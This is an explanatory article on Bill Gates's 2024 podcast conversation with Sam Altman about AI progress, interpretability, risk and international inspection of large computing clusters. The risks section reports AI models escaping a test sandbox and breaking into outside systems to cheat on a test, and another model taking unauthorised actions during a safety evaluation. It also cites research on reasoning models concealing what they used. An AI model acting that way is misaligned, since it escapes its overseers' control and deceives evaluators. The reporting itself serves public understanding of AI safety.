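# Bill Gates and Sam Altman on superintelligence and AI risk: the Unconfuse Me conversation of January 2024

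## How the episode was made and reported

*Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates* is a podcast in which Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, interviewed people about subjects he wanted to understand better. Its sixth episode, released on 11 January 2024, is a 33-minute conversation with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. They talked about how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) would improve, how governments might control the most powerful systems, and what people would do if machines took over most of the work. They also compared favourite records and phone apps.

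Gates's website, Gates Notes, produced *Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates*. It released a short trailer in June 2023 and then seven episodes, with no eighth listed as of June 2026.

| Episode | Date | Guest | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 July 2023 | Seth Rogen and Lauren Miller Rogen | Alzheimer's disease |
| 2 | 10 August 2023 | Sal Khan | AI in education |
| 3 | 24 August 2023 | Questlove | Plant-based food |
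| 4 | 7 September 2023 | John McWhorter | How languages work |
| 5 | 16 November 2023 | Yejin Choi | The science of AI |
| 6 | 11 January 2024 | Sam Altman | The future of AI |
| 7 | 1 February 2024 | Hannah Ritchie | Climate and human progress |

ChatGPT runs on large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and then write by predicting what comes next. They read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4, released in mid-March 2023 (BigDATAwire, 2023), was OpenAI's strongest public model when Gates and Altman recorded their conversation. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication.

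AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Gates had defined it a little differently in his March 2023 essay *The Age of AI has Begun*, as software that can learn any task or subject. In the episode he also spoke of "AGI+", meaning something beyond AGI, but didn't define it. An AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work is usually called a superintelligence. Neither man used that word on the podcast, though Altman said that "we are going to have things that are smarter than us". Gates had used it in his essay, where he wrote that superintelligent AIs were "in our future" and that the breakthrough that would lead to them might be a decade or a century away.

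### Gates, Microsoft and OpenAI

Gates was not a neutral interviewer, since he had founded Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, with Paul Allen in 1975 and had known OpenAI almost from its beginning. In 2025 he told Peter Lee, the president of Microsoft Research, that he had visited OpenAI soon after it was created. He recalled seeing an early language model called GPT-2, a robot arm being trained to handle objects as people do, and programs that played the video game Dota. In his essay, he wrote that he had been meeting regularly with the OpenAI team since 2016.

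Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion, partly out of fear of Google. In an email that year, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, warned Gates and Satya Nadella, the company's chief executive, that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning (Fortune, 2024). Gates doubted that OpenAI was the answer. Nadella later remembered him saying "you're going to burn this billion dollars" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). By October 2025, Microsoft had invested $13 billion and held 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion.

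Gates's role in the partnership is disputed. He left Microsoft's board in 2020, but in April 2024 Business Insider reported that he was still advising Nadella on AI strategy, reviewing products and recruiting executives. According to Quartz's summary of the report, Microsoft executives also credited him with brokering the OpenAI deal after courting the company and Altman since 2016, and one source called the two men "good friends". Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw rejected the picture of Gates "pulling strings" as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Laptop Mag's *Bill Gates isn't the conductor driving the Microsoft AI train*.

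The account of Gates as a broker does not fit easily with Nadella's account of him as a doubter, though both may be true of different moments. Neither is strong evidence, because the first comes from unnamed executives and the second from a chief executive looking back on a bet that paid off. Gates describes a more modest role for himself than Business Insider does, but still an insider's role. Windows Report's *Report suggests Bill Gates remains at the helm of affairs at Microsoft* reproduced remarks in which he said that he spent "maybe 10%" of his time with Microsoft's product groups and had given OpenAI feedback over a summer. He did not mention this advisory work on the podcast. He did praise Nadella for coupling OpenAI to a large software company, and he recalled watching a demonstration and wondering where the revenue would come from, which fits Nadella's memory fairly well.

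### The biology exam

Gates opened the conversation by telling Altman that he had been "very skeptical" and had not expected ChatGPT "to get so good". In mid-2022 he had challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass the Advanced Placement exam in biology, a university-level test for American secondary-school pupils, marked from 1 to 5. He chose biology because he thought the exam required critical thinking as well as recall, and he wanted the model to answer questions it had not been specifically trained to answer.

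Gates told the story at length to Sal Khan, the founder of the free tutoring site Khan Academy, in the second episode of *Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates* (2023). In June 2022 Gates still thought of OpenAI's model as "kind of an idiot savant". He told the company that he would pay no attention until it scored a 5, and expected that to give him three years to work on HIV and malaria. In late August Altman and Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's leaders, asked to come and show him something. About thirty people gathered at his house in early September. Gates called what he saw the most stunning demonstration of his life, on a level with the graphical user interface from Xerox's research centre that had set Microsoft's course for about fifteen years.

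The model, an early version of GPT-4, got 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions right. It then wrote answers to six open-ended questions, and an outside expert gave it an overall score of 5. Somebody also asked it what to say to the father of a sick child, and Gates thought its reply was better than most people in the room would have given.

Altman said on the podcast that when OpenAI promised Gates a demonstration, it had not yet trained the model but was fairly confident of getting the result that later amazed him. Its confidence came from scaling laws, which are regularities that let researchers predict how much a model will improve as they train it with more data and compute.

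Khan's account gives some reason for caution about the score. OpenAI had approached him too, a couple of weeks before it finished a first round of training, because it wanted the model to be very good at this exam. Khan Academy owned a large library of practice questions, and OpenAI asked whether it could use them "to either evaluate or train". Khan did not say which it did. If the questions went into training, 59 out of 60 is weaker evidence that the model could apply biological knowledge to unfamiliar problems, which was what Gates wanted to test. The reply about the sick child is harder to explain by training on practice questions, but nobody graded it.

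Gates's versions of the story also differ in small ways. In his essay, he wrote that he had set the challenge because he was "so excited" by OpenAI's work, but five months later he told Khan he had thought the thing impractical. He repeated the sceptical version, which makes the better story, to Altman. In the account he gave Khan, the demonstration came about three months after the challenge; in the one he gave Lee in 2025, it came "about six months" after.

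### A conversation from autumn 2023

The episode was recorded at least eight weeks before its release, probably in October or early November 2023. The transcript, which the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reprinted in full beneath a translation in *全文来了!当比尔·盖茨对话奥特曼* (2024), doesn't include a recording date, but several remarks narrow it down. Gates mentions a Senate session on AI that he and Altman had both attended, which fits the closed forum that Senate leaders held in mid-September 2023. Altman says that OpenAI has "launched images and audio", features that reached ChatGPT later that month. He also says that his tour of world capitals took place "this year" and that GPT-3, a model from the middle of 2020, has been out for a little over three years. The latest possible date is 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and Gates put the recording "a little while" before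 that.

The board said it had dismissed Altman because he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees publicly backed him, and he got his job back within days. Gates, who said the dismissal had taken him "completely by surprise", recorded a new introduction and a short call with Altman to run before the earlier conversation.

The call lasts only a few sentences. Gates says "It's been so crazy" and asks how Altman and the team are doing. Altman answers that people say the team has never felt more productive or more optimistic, and he calls what happened "a real moment of growing up for us". Gates replies "Fantastic", then tells listeners that the conversation will not cover the dismissal but that they will hear about Altman's commitment to safe and responsible AI.

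The main conversation was recorded before OpenAI's directors tried to remove Altman, but the call took place shortly afterwards. Gates did not ask during the call why they had done it or whether the company's oversight had changed, which was a large omission for a programme about who should control very powerful AI. The timing also makes some of what follows sound odd, as when Gates congratulates Altman on "still holding on to an incredible team".

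### What the coverage picked out

Axios had the episode before its release and published the first report. Axios' *Even Bill Gates was surprised by ChatGPT* began with Gates's admission of surprise, then turned to Altman's suggestion of international inspections for the few largest computing clusters. The report was mostly accurate but made two important errors. It said that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Altman's model for such a body, regulates nuclear weapons, but the agency checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. It also said that Altman expected rapid progress towards systems with 100,000 or a million times the compute of GPT-4. He had called those systems "still hypothetical" and mentioned them to show which machines a global regulator should worry about. The report mentioned the two men's favourite apps but not jobs, human purpose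 or the chance of an AI system taking control.

The technology forum Slashdot summarized the conversation in *Bill Gates Interviews Sam Altman, Who Predicts Fastest Tech Revolution 'By Far'*. The summary quoted long passages on how models work and what they would do next, along with Altman's worry about how fast society would have to adapt. It left out regulation and the dangers that Gates had listed.

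Most of the comments underneath were about whether GPT-4 was any good. Some users described it as a fancy autocomplete, while others said it was already helping them with legal research and programming. A few discussed the interview itself. One dismissed it as "typical investor fodder". Another complained that Altman was talking to "one of his big investors" and wanted a journalist who would press him on the boardroom crisis. This was not quite accurate, since the investor was Microsoft and Gates had left its board, but the criticism of the interview is fair, and the added call supports it.

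Storyboard18, an Indian trade publication, did cover human purpose, but it mixed up the speakers. It says Altman answered Gates's worries "with optimism" by wondering whether a generation that grows up without scarcity will work out how to organise society. In the transcript, Gates says this, then adds that scarcity has so shaped his own mind that he has trouble thinking about the question. Altman's reply, "That's what I tell myself too", only makes sense if Gates had just spoken. The article also attributes to Gates a remark by Altman, that experts had once expected automation to reach blue-collar work first. The first error is more serious because it presents two men who admitted to the same puzzlement as a worrier and an optimist in debate, and leaves out Gates's frankest admission of the half-hour.

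Wallstreetcn opened with the question of where humans would go once AI matured and with Altman's prediction that today's models would come to look stupid. It then printed the whole conversation, so readers could check who had said what.

The public heard a journalist ask Altman about his dismissal on 28 January, when CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2024) broadcast separate interviews with him and Gates from the World Economic Forum in Davos. Gates talked mainly about global health, and showed a cheap AI ultrasound device meant to warn pregnant women of a difficult birth. Zakaria asked Altman what he had learned from the boardroom affair. "I'm trying to think what I can say," Altman began, and then said that each step towards very powerful AI makes everyone involved behave more strangely. He expected more strange events as the technology advanced, and said that the company would have been fine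 without him.

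## How fast models would improve, and whether anyone would understand them

Altman told Gates that AI would stay on "a very steep improvement curve" for at least the next five or ten years. Over the next two years, he expected progress in multimodality (handling speech, images and eventually video as well as text), reasoning, reliability and personalisation, including the use of a person's email and calendar. He thought reasoning might matter most, because GPT-4 could reason "in only extremely limited ways".

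The multimodal and personal features came roughly on time. From May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o took in speech and images directly. The company put its video generator Sora on sale that December, and during 2025 ChatGPT gained a memory of past conversations and links to email and calendars. Altman ran the company building these features, so he was describing a product plan as much as making a forecast. His forecasts about reasoning and reliability test his judgement better, because those were open research problems.

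Altman has not softened his view of the pace. While promoting GPT-5 in 2025, he told the interviewer Cleo Abram that no technology in history had improved so much so fast, according to a transcript from The Singju Post. The five-year end of his forecast falls in late 2028. Three years in, improvement has not levelled off, and the best evidence is a problem Gates gave as an example of a hard one.

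### The same compute as "The"

Gates said that if someone asked GPT-4 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, each word would get "the same compute as saying, 'The.'" A language model produces each token by passing the text so far through a fixed series of layers. This takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter (an adjustable number in the model), so a model that uses 100 billion parameters performs about 200 billion operations for each token, however easy or hard that token is. Gates suspected that difficult mathematics would require a model to repeat its transformations "an arbitrary number of times", under more complex control.

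Altman agreed. "At a minimum," he said, models needed "some sort of adaptive compute", meaning more computation for harder questions, and might need "much more sophisticated things beyond it".

OpenAI released its answer, a model called o1, on 12 September 2024, less than a year after the recording. Researchers already knew that a model did better if it wrote out its steps, because every extra token brings another pass through the layers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how the company trained o1 to do this well using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to success. o1 learned to break problems into parts, detect its own mistakes and try another approach when one failed. Gates's description of the single step still holds, since each token takes about as much calculation as any other, but o1 can vary the number of tokens it writes. If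 the model in the example above writes 10,000 tokens of working before it answers, it does about 10,000 times as much calculation as it would for "The".

On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt, while GPT-4o solved 12%. o1's accuracy rose smoothly when OpenAI plotted it against the logarithm of the compute used for thinking, so each further gain required multiplying the compute. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the improvement over GPT-4o varied by subject. The score rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics, but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology, the subject Gates had chosen for his challenge. This is probably because the physics questions reward long calculation, while the biology questions depend more on knowing facts.

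Later models also seem to spend more effort on harder problems. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared the number of tokens that models wrote with the time people took on the same 160 puzzles, which asked for the most likely explanation of some facts. The two measures rose together. People also did worse on the puzzles that most models failed. They were right 48.7% of the time on puzzles that at least three-quarters of the models failed, and 84.6% of the time on puzzles that at least three-quarters solved.

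### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the prime numbers, which thin out irregularly as numbers grow. Riemann tied their distribution to what is now called the zeta function, and a proof of his conjecture about that function would establish tight bounds on how many primes there are below any given number. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof.

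On the day o1 came out, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, used the same example as Gates, the Riemann hypothesis. In a post reproduced on the reference page *o1* (2024), he wrote that OpenAI wanted future models to think for "hours, days, even weeks", and he asked what people would pay for a proof of the hypothesis. By July 2025 OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its team explained in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that it had stretched thinking time from seconds to hours. In a post that month, the programmer Simon Willison quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt, whose answer to whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon was "Obviously not" (Willison (2025)). Litt pointed out that Olympiad contestants spend about an hour and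 a half on each problem, while research takes months or years.

Litt's caution still looked sound in August 2026. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had asked its model Claude to try to solve the hypothesis. Claude failed but produced a new result on a related question. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

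On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it, along with a generalisation to a wider family of functions. He released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) observed in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof's 17 million lines are probably more Lean than people have ever written.

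Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explained on the day of the announcement that people would still have to check that the theorem in the Lean files really was the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, set out the formal statements and explained why they express the intended claims. He compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran a second, independently written checker over the nearly 1.5 million declarations involved, which found no errors. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which six checkers also accepted.

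A model did "do the Riemann hypothesis" about three years after Gates made the remark. It needed adaptive compute, as Altman had said, and some of the more sophisticated things he thought might lie beyond it. Alpöge directed the work over weeks, starting from an analogy with a simpler case, and Claude carried the argument into areas of mathematics that he had not mastered. Mathematicians could be certain that the proof was right before any of them could explain it, and people are still working to understand it. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

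### One good answer in 10,000

To illustrate GPT-4's unreliability, Altman said that if you ask it most questions 10,000 times, one of the answers is "probably pretty good", but the model "doesn't always know which one".

If each attempt independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being good, the chance that 10,000 attempts all fail is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one good answer is therefore about 63%, and raising it to 95% would take about 30,000 attempts. Someone or something must still pick out the good answer, and even a very accurate judge may not be enough. If a judge approves every good answer but also one bad answer in 1,000, it will approve, on average, about ten bad answers for each good one.

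OpenAI ran something close to this experiment with a version of o1 trained for programming. The model wrote many candidate programs for each problem in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allows 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI used tests and a scoring model to choose which 50 to submit. These scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for random selection. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the score rose to 362, above the gold-medal threshold. The model could already write gold-medal programs in 2024, but the selection method missed many of them.

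Mathematics and programming have advanced so quickly partly because answers in both can be checked reliably. Lean accepts a valid proof and rejects an invalid one, so a model can fail any number of times and use up only compute. These failures tend to go unreported. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved ten mathematical problems, each for under $2,000, whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them.

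Most questions have no such judge, and repeating them helps less than it would if a model's errors were independent. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on graduate economics problems, asking each problem five times. The best model got 83% of the standard versions right and the median model 58%. When the problems included a red herring, accuracy among models giving only an answer fell from 55% to 44%, but their answers were just as stable from one round to the next (an index of 0.867, against 0.860 without the red herring). Asking again doesn't help when a model makes the same mistake every time, so consistency is not a reliable sign that an answer is correct.

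Altman wanted the best answer every time, and models come closest to that on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, they averaged 85.8%, and the weakest of the 18 scored far lower. Much of that drop is due to small error rates adding up, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions in a row right only 89% of the time. The test is also deliberately hard, because at least one model from a panel of five had already failed each seed question. A business that wants to automate a routine task without checking each result still needs the stricter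 measure.

Altman's other complaint was that GPT-4 couldn't identify which of its answers were good. The leading models of late 2026 differ widely in this ability. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and lets them decline to answer. It reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The month before, it reported a figure of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). OpenAI's olympiad team counted training a model to give "no answer" as an important advance in reliability. Gemini's low figure shows that developers can train models to do this, but OpenAI's own flagship still guessed more often than it declined.

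### The falling price of an answer

When Gates asked about cost, Altman said OpenAI had cut the cost of running GPT-3 by a factor of 40 in a little over three years. He would "bet" that the cost of GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, had already fallen by a factor of close to 10. He knew of no technology whose cost had fallen faster, and called the decline "way better than Moore's Law", the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

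A 40-fold fall in cost over that time is roughly threefold a year. Moore's law would give about a threefold improvement over the whole period, so the comparison was fair if the figure was right, though only OpenAI could see its own costs. The research group Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), found a much steeper decline of about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an answer would become more than 4,000 times cheaper over the period in Altman's example.

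The two figures differ because Altman tracked the cost of running one model, GPT-3, while Epoch AI tracked the cost of the cheapest model that could reach a fixed benchmark score. Altman's figure reflects improvements in chips and software. Epoch AI's also includes the savings from replacing a large old model with a small new one. Altman mentioned these savings when he said OpenAI could "get more ability into a smaller model", but his figure for GPT-3 left most of them out. Epoch AI's measure is more useful to someone who wants a job done and doesn't care which model does it. In its example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

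Altman predicted that the cost of intelligence would fall "so close to zero" that it would transform society. So far he has been right for any fixed task, but adaptive compute gives people a reason to buy far more compute for the hardest tasks. OpenAI's bill was up to $2,000 per mathematical problem, and Willison reported that Anthropic had spent $100,000 on tokens to search for weaknesses in cryptography. In 2023, when a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month, nobody could have bought either result.

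### Looking inside

Gates first asked Altman about interpretability, research that tries to explain what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. "We know the numbers, we can watch it multiply," Gates said, but he asked where in the model Shakespeare was encoded and whether anyone would come to understand it. "A hundred percent," Altman replied. He said nobody is going to slice up a living brain to watch it change, but a model "we can perfectly x-ray". He conceded that current understanding was low, and he found this "even less satisfying" because researchers could run any test they liked.

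Gates was "pretty sure" that people would understand the models within five years, or by late 2028, and he expected that knowledge to make training more efficient and answers more accurate. Altman again said "a hundred percent", but then discussed how science later explains lucky discoveries and gave no date. The Decoder's report *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says rapid impact of AI on the job market* nevertheless credited the five-year forecast to Altman.

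A network's internal activity is hard to interpret because the network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which describes a way to separate these concepts. They trained a second network to represent the activity in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary of up to 34 million. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in photographs. When the researchers set that feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model began describing itself as the bridge.

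That comes close to answering Gates's question, though it concerns a bridge and not a playwright. But the features accounted for only about two-thirds of the variation in the model's activity at the one point the researchers studied. Claude could list every London borough, but they found features for only about 60% of them. Nine days after the paper appeared, at a United Nations summit in Geneva, Altman told Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, that "we certainly have not solved interpretability."

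In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced whole chains of steps in a model's computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the school method of carrying the one. Their tracing method gave them a satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, most of them short.

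Reasoning models seemed to offer an easier way to understand AI, since they write out their reasoning. When OpenAI launched o1, it suggested that people might "read the mind" of a model this way, provided the text was faithful and legible. But the text often isn't faithful. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to questions and examined the cases where a model used one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%.

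Gates's prediction has two years left, and whether it proves right will depend on what he meant by understanding. Researchers can find many concepts inside a model and explain some short calculations. That is much more than they could do in 2023, but they are still far from explaining how a model writes a long proof. Gates's expectation about the benefits of understanding has held up less well. The biggest advance since the podcast, reasoning, came from reinforcement learning and more compute, and its inventors did not need to know how the networks worked inside. Eric Ho, who has a commercial interest as the founder of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a promise similar to Gates's in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, where he looks forward to replacing "witchcraft" with deliberate engineering.

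### Yejin Choi's doubts

Gates had heard a less confident view from Yejin Choi, a computer scientist then at the University of Washington, in the podcast's previous episode. Choi told him that models could be highly capable and still fail at simple things. She had given an example in a TED talk in April 2023. When asked how long thirty pieces of clothing would take to dry in the sun if five took five hours, GPT-4 said thirty hours. Choi also regarded models' opacity as a problem in itself and wanted more work on smaller and more open models.

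Models still fail at some simple tasks, as she observed, but less often and on different kinds of task. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the remaining wrong answers in their test involved visual perception, and that extra thinking helped much less there than with text. The best models now have little trouble with written puzzles like the one about the clothes. Their mistakes are also not all as alien as the one on that puzzle, since models and people agreed closely about which explanation puzzles were hard.

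On smaller and open models, events have supported her more than a listener to the conversation with Altman would have expected. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek published the parameters of R1, which reasons in much the same way, so anyone could download and study it. Small models also account for much of the fall in cost that Epoch AI measured. The most capable systems, however, have stayed large and closed. For example, only Anthropic can examine the inner workings of the model that helped to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although anyone can download the proof and check it.

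## Which dangers worried them, and whether the largest systems could be inspected

Towards the end of the conversation, Gates told Altman that three things would worry him if AI reached AGI or "AGI+". One was that "a bad guy is in control of the system". He hoped good people with equally powerful systems would keep this danger small. Another was that the system might take control itself. "For some reasons, I'm less concerned about that," he said, without giving the reasons, but he was glad that other people were concerned. The third was human purpose, which puzzled him most.

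Altman responded only to the worry about purpose. He did not say how a company might keep a powerful system away from a bad actor or whether he thought a system could escape human control, and Gates didn't press him on either.

Gates had said more about both dangers in his March 2023 essay. He wrote of "the threat posed by humans armed with AI" and wanted governments to work with companies to limit it. He also asked whether a machine might decide that humans are a threat, or stop caring about them. He answered "Possibly," but thought the problem was no more urgent than it had been a few months before. BigDATAwire's account of the essay includes two likely reasons for his calm: AI did not control the physical world, and it did not set its own goals. Both were true of AI in early 2023, but they offer little reassurance about AGI+, which he and Altman were discussing.

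Gates's July 2023 essay *The risks of AI are real but manageable* opens with the question of what would happen if a future AI wanted to get rid of humanity. Time listed five other risks from the essay: deepfakes and misinformation, cyberattacks, job losses, bias and fabrication, and pupils who never learn to write. Gates based his case for calm on history, arguing that societies had made cars tolerable with speed limits and licences and would do the same with AI.

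### Whether equal power protects anyone

The July essay also contains an early version of the argument from equal power. *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023) reports that Gates opposed a pause in AI development because criminals would not pause, and security teams needed tools as good as theirs. He later went further, telling the podcast *Leading* that the important thing was for the good side to have "better AIs than the bad guys", according to PC Gamer.

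The difference between "equal" and "better" matters because attack is often easier than defence. In computer security, a software company can search its own code before anyone else sees it, and once it repairs a flaw, no attacker can use it. But an attacker needs only one flaw that the company missed. If a program has 200 independent flaws and the company repairs each with 99% probability, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. An attacker with an equally good tool will probably get in. Defenders do better if a developer gives them the tool first, though that advantage lasts only until somebody else releases a comparable model. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *'A billion deaths'*, Anthropic restricted access to its model Mythos in April 2026 because of the model's ability to launch cyberattacks.

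Equal power helps even less against biological attack. Even if one AI could design a vaccine as quickly as another could design a pathogen, factories would still have to make the vaccine and nurses would have to give it to billions of people, while the pathogen would spread unaided. Gates had warned about slow responses to epidemics since a 2015 TED talk, so it is odd that he didn't make an exception for biology when he offered Altman the argument.

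Two later incidents bear on the danger that worried Gates less, that of AI taking over. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment meant to keep them off the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that they then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. OpenAI said they had been "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal. Anthropic temporarily halted training of some unreleased models after Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. None of these models was taking over in the sense Gates meant. But no bad actor was directing them, and they had adopted intermediate goals that nobody gave them, which weakens one of his reasons for being calm in 2023.

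Gates told GeekWire in August 2026 that the industry was "in the process of crossing" several thresholds it had once called dangerous, including loss of control. A month later, he still ranked misuse as the more imminent danger. Altman said in October 2025 that he worried less about an AI that deliberately takes over than about one that persuades people by accident, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. That remark, made about two years after his conversation with Gates, is the closest thing to a reply to Gates's second worry.

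### Inspectors for five clusters

Gates and Altman had discussed regulation earlier in the episode, starting with the Senate session they both attended in September 2023. Gates was pleased that about 30 senators had come to learn. He recalled them admitting that they "blew it on social media" and wanting to do better with AI. He said he still wasn't sure how to deal with polarisation. Altman didn't understand why the government had been so ineffective there, and thought the failure was worth studying. Gates then asked him what sort of rules he had in mind for AI.

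Altman began by warning that it would be easy to regulate too much. He would let each country make its own decisions about copyright and what models may say. For the "still hypothetical" systems with 100,000 or a million times the compute of GPT-4, he suggested a global agency like the IAEA. After Gates objected, he described how it might work:

1. Governments agree on a very high threshold for computing clusters, which are large groups of chips that work together. Given the cost, Altman guessed that about five clusters in the world would exceed it.
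2. Whoever runs such a cluster accepts "the equivalent of international weapons inspectors".
3. The developer opens the model trained there to a safety audit.
4. The model has to pass tests during training and again before deployment.

For everyone below the threshold, the rule would be "do what you want". Altman did not say what the tests would measure, who would write them or what would happen to a model that failed.

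The idea came from OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman published on 22 May with his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Quartz reported that he had called earlier that month for a new agency to license the development of large models. The three men proposed an international authority for projects above a certain level of capability or compute, which could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely a developer deployed a model. Companies would first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then write them into law. They opposed licences and audits for projects below the threshold, so the scheme would have exempted everything OpenAI was selling in 2023.

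The podcast does not mention one suggestion the three men made in their May statement, that the world might agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. Such a limit would have been a slowdown, and that autumn Altman told Gates that anything that "comes across as asking for a slowdown" would be really hard to achieve.

### The nuclear comparison

Gates replied that nuclear regulation works on the civilian side because everyone wants to share safety practices, but that cooperation over weapons is different. To stop the whole world from doing something dangerous, he said, "you'd almost want global government", but countries already find it hard to cooperate on climate and terrorism. He added that people cite competition between the United States and China as a reason not to slow down at all, and asked whether any slowdown would be hard to enforce.

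In his July 2023 essay, Gates had taken a more positive view of the same history, crediting the nonproliferation regime, despite its faults, with preventing the nuclear war his generation had feared. The objection he raised with Altman describes how the IAEA works more accurately than the essay does.

IAEA inspectors visit civilian reactors and fuel plants, where they measure uranium and plutonium, fix seals, install cameras and compare what they find with the operator's records. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept these checks on all their nuclear material. The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, admit inspectors only to civilian sites that they choose to offer, and the agency has no authority over their warheads. Axios and Wallstreetcn's summary of the episode, *比尔·盖茨对话OpenAI Altman*, both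 wrongly described the agency as a regulator of nuclear weapons, a mistake that Altman's phrase "weapons inspectors" could easily lead to.

An AI agency built on this model would therefore be weakest in the two countries most likely to contain the five clusters. Trained models would also be harder to track than plutonium, which is scarce and detectable, because a thief can copy a model's file. Altman's scheme avoids part of this problem by inspecting the clusters, which are expensive, use enormous amounts of electricity and depend on chips from very few suppliers.

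Altman's answer to Gates was mainly about presentation. He argued that countries that would reject a slowdown might accept inspections, and said he had found "almost universal support" among heads of state on his world tour. He didn't name them, and it is easy for a leader to support an agency that doesn't exist. Presenting the plan as inspections also doesn't solve the problem of enforcement. Inspections protect people only if a model can fail them, and a developer whose model fails has to wait while a rival outside the scheme carries on.

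Altman conceded that the scheme would not "save us from everything" and that much smaller systems would still go wrong, in some cases "probably pretty badly wrong". This matters for Gates's first worry, because a bad actor doesn't need one of the world's five largest clusters to misuse a model. As costs fall, systems that were once the most capable also drop below any fixed threshold.

### Where the threshold would fall

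Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2×10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4. A hundred thousand times that is 2×10^30, and a million times is 2×10^31. Lawmakers have set far lower thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's law on frontier models applies above 10^26. The largest training run in Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 was xAI's Grok 4.

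| Level | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 | 2×10^25 | 1 |
| California threshold | 10^26 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | 25 |
| Altman's hypothetical systems | 2×10^30 to 2×10^31 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 |

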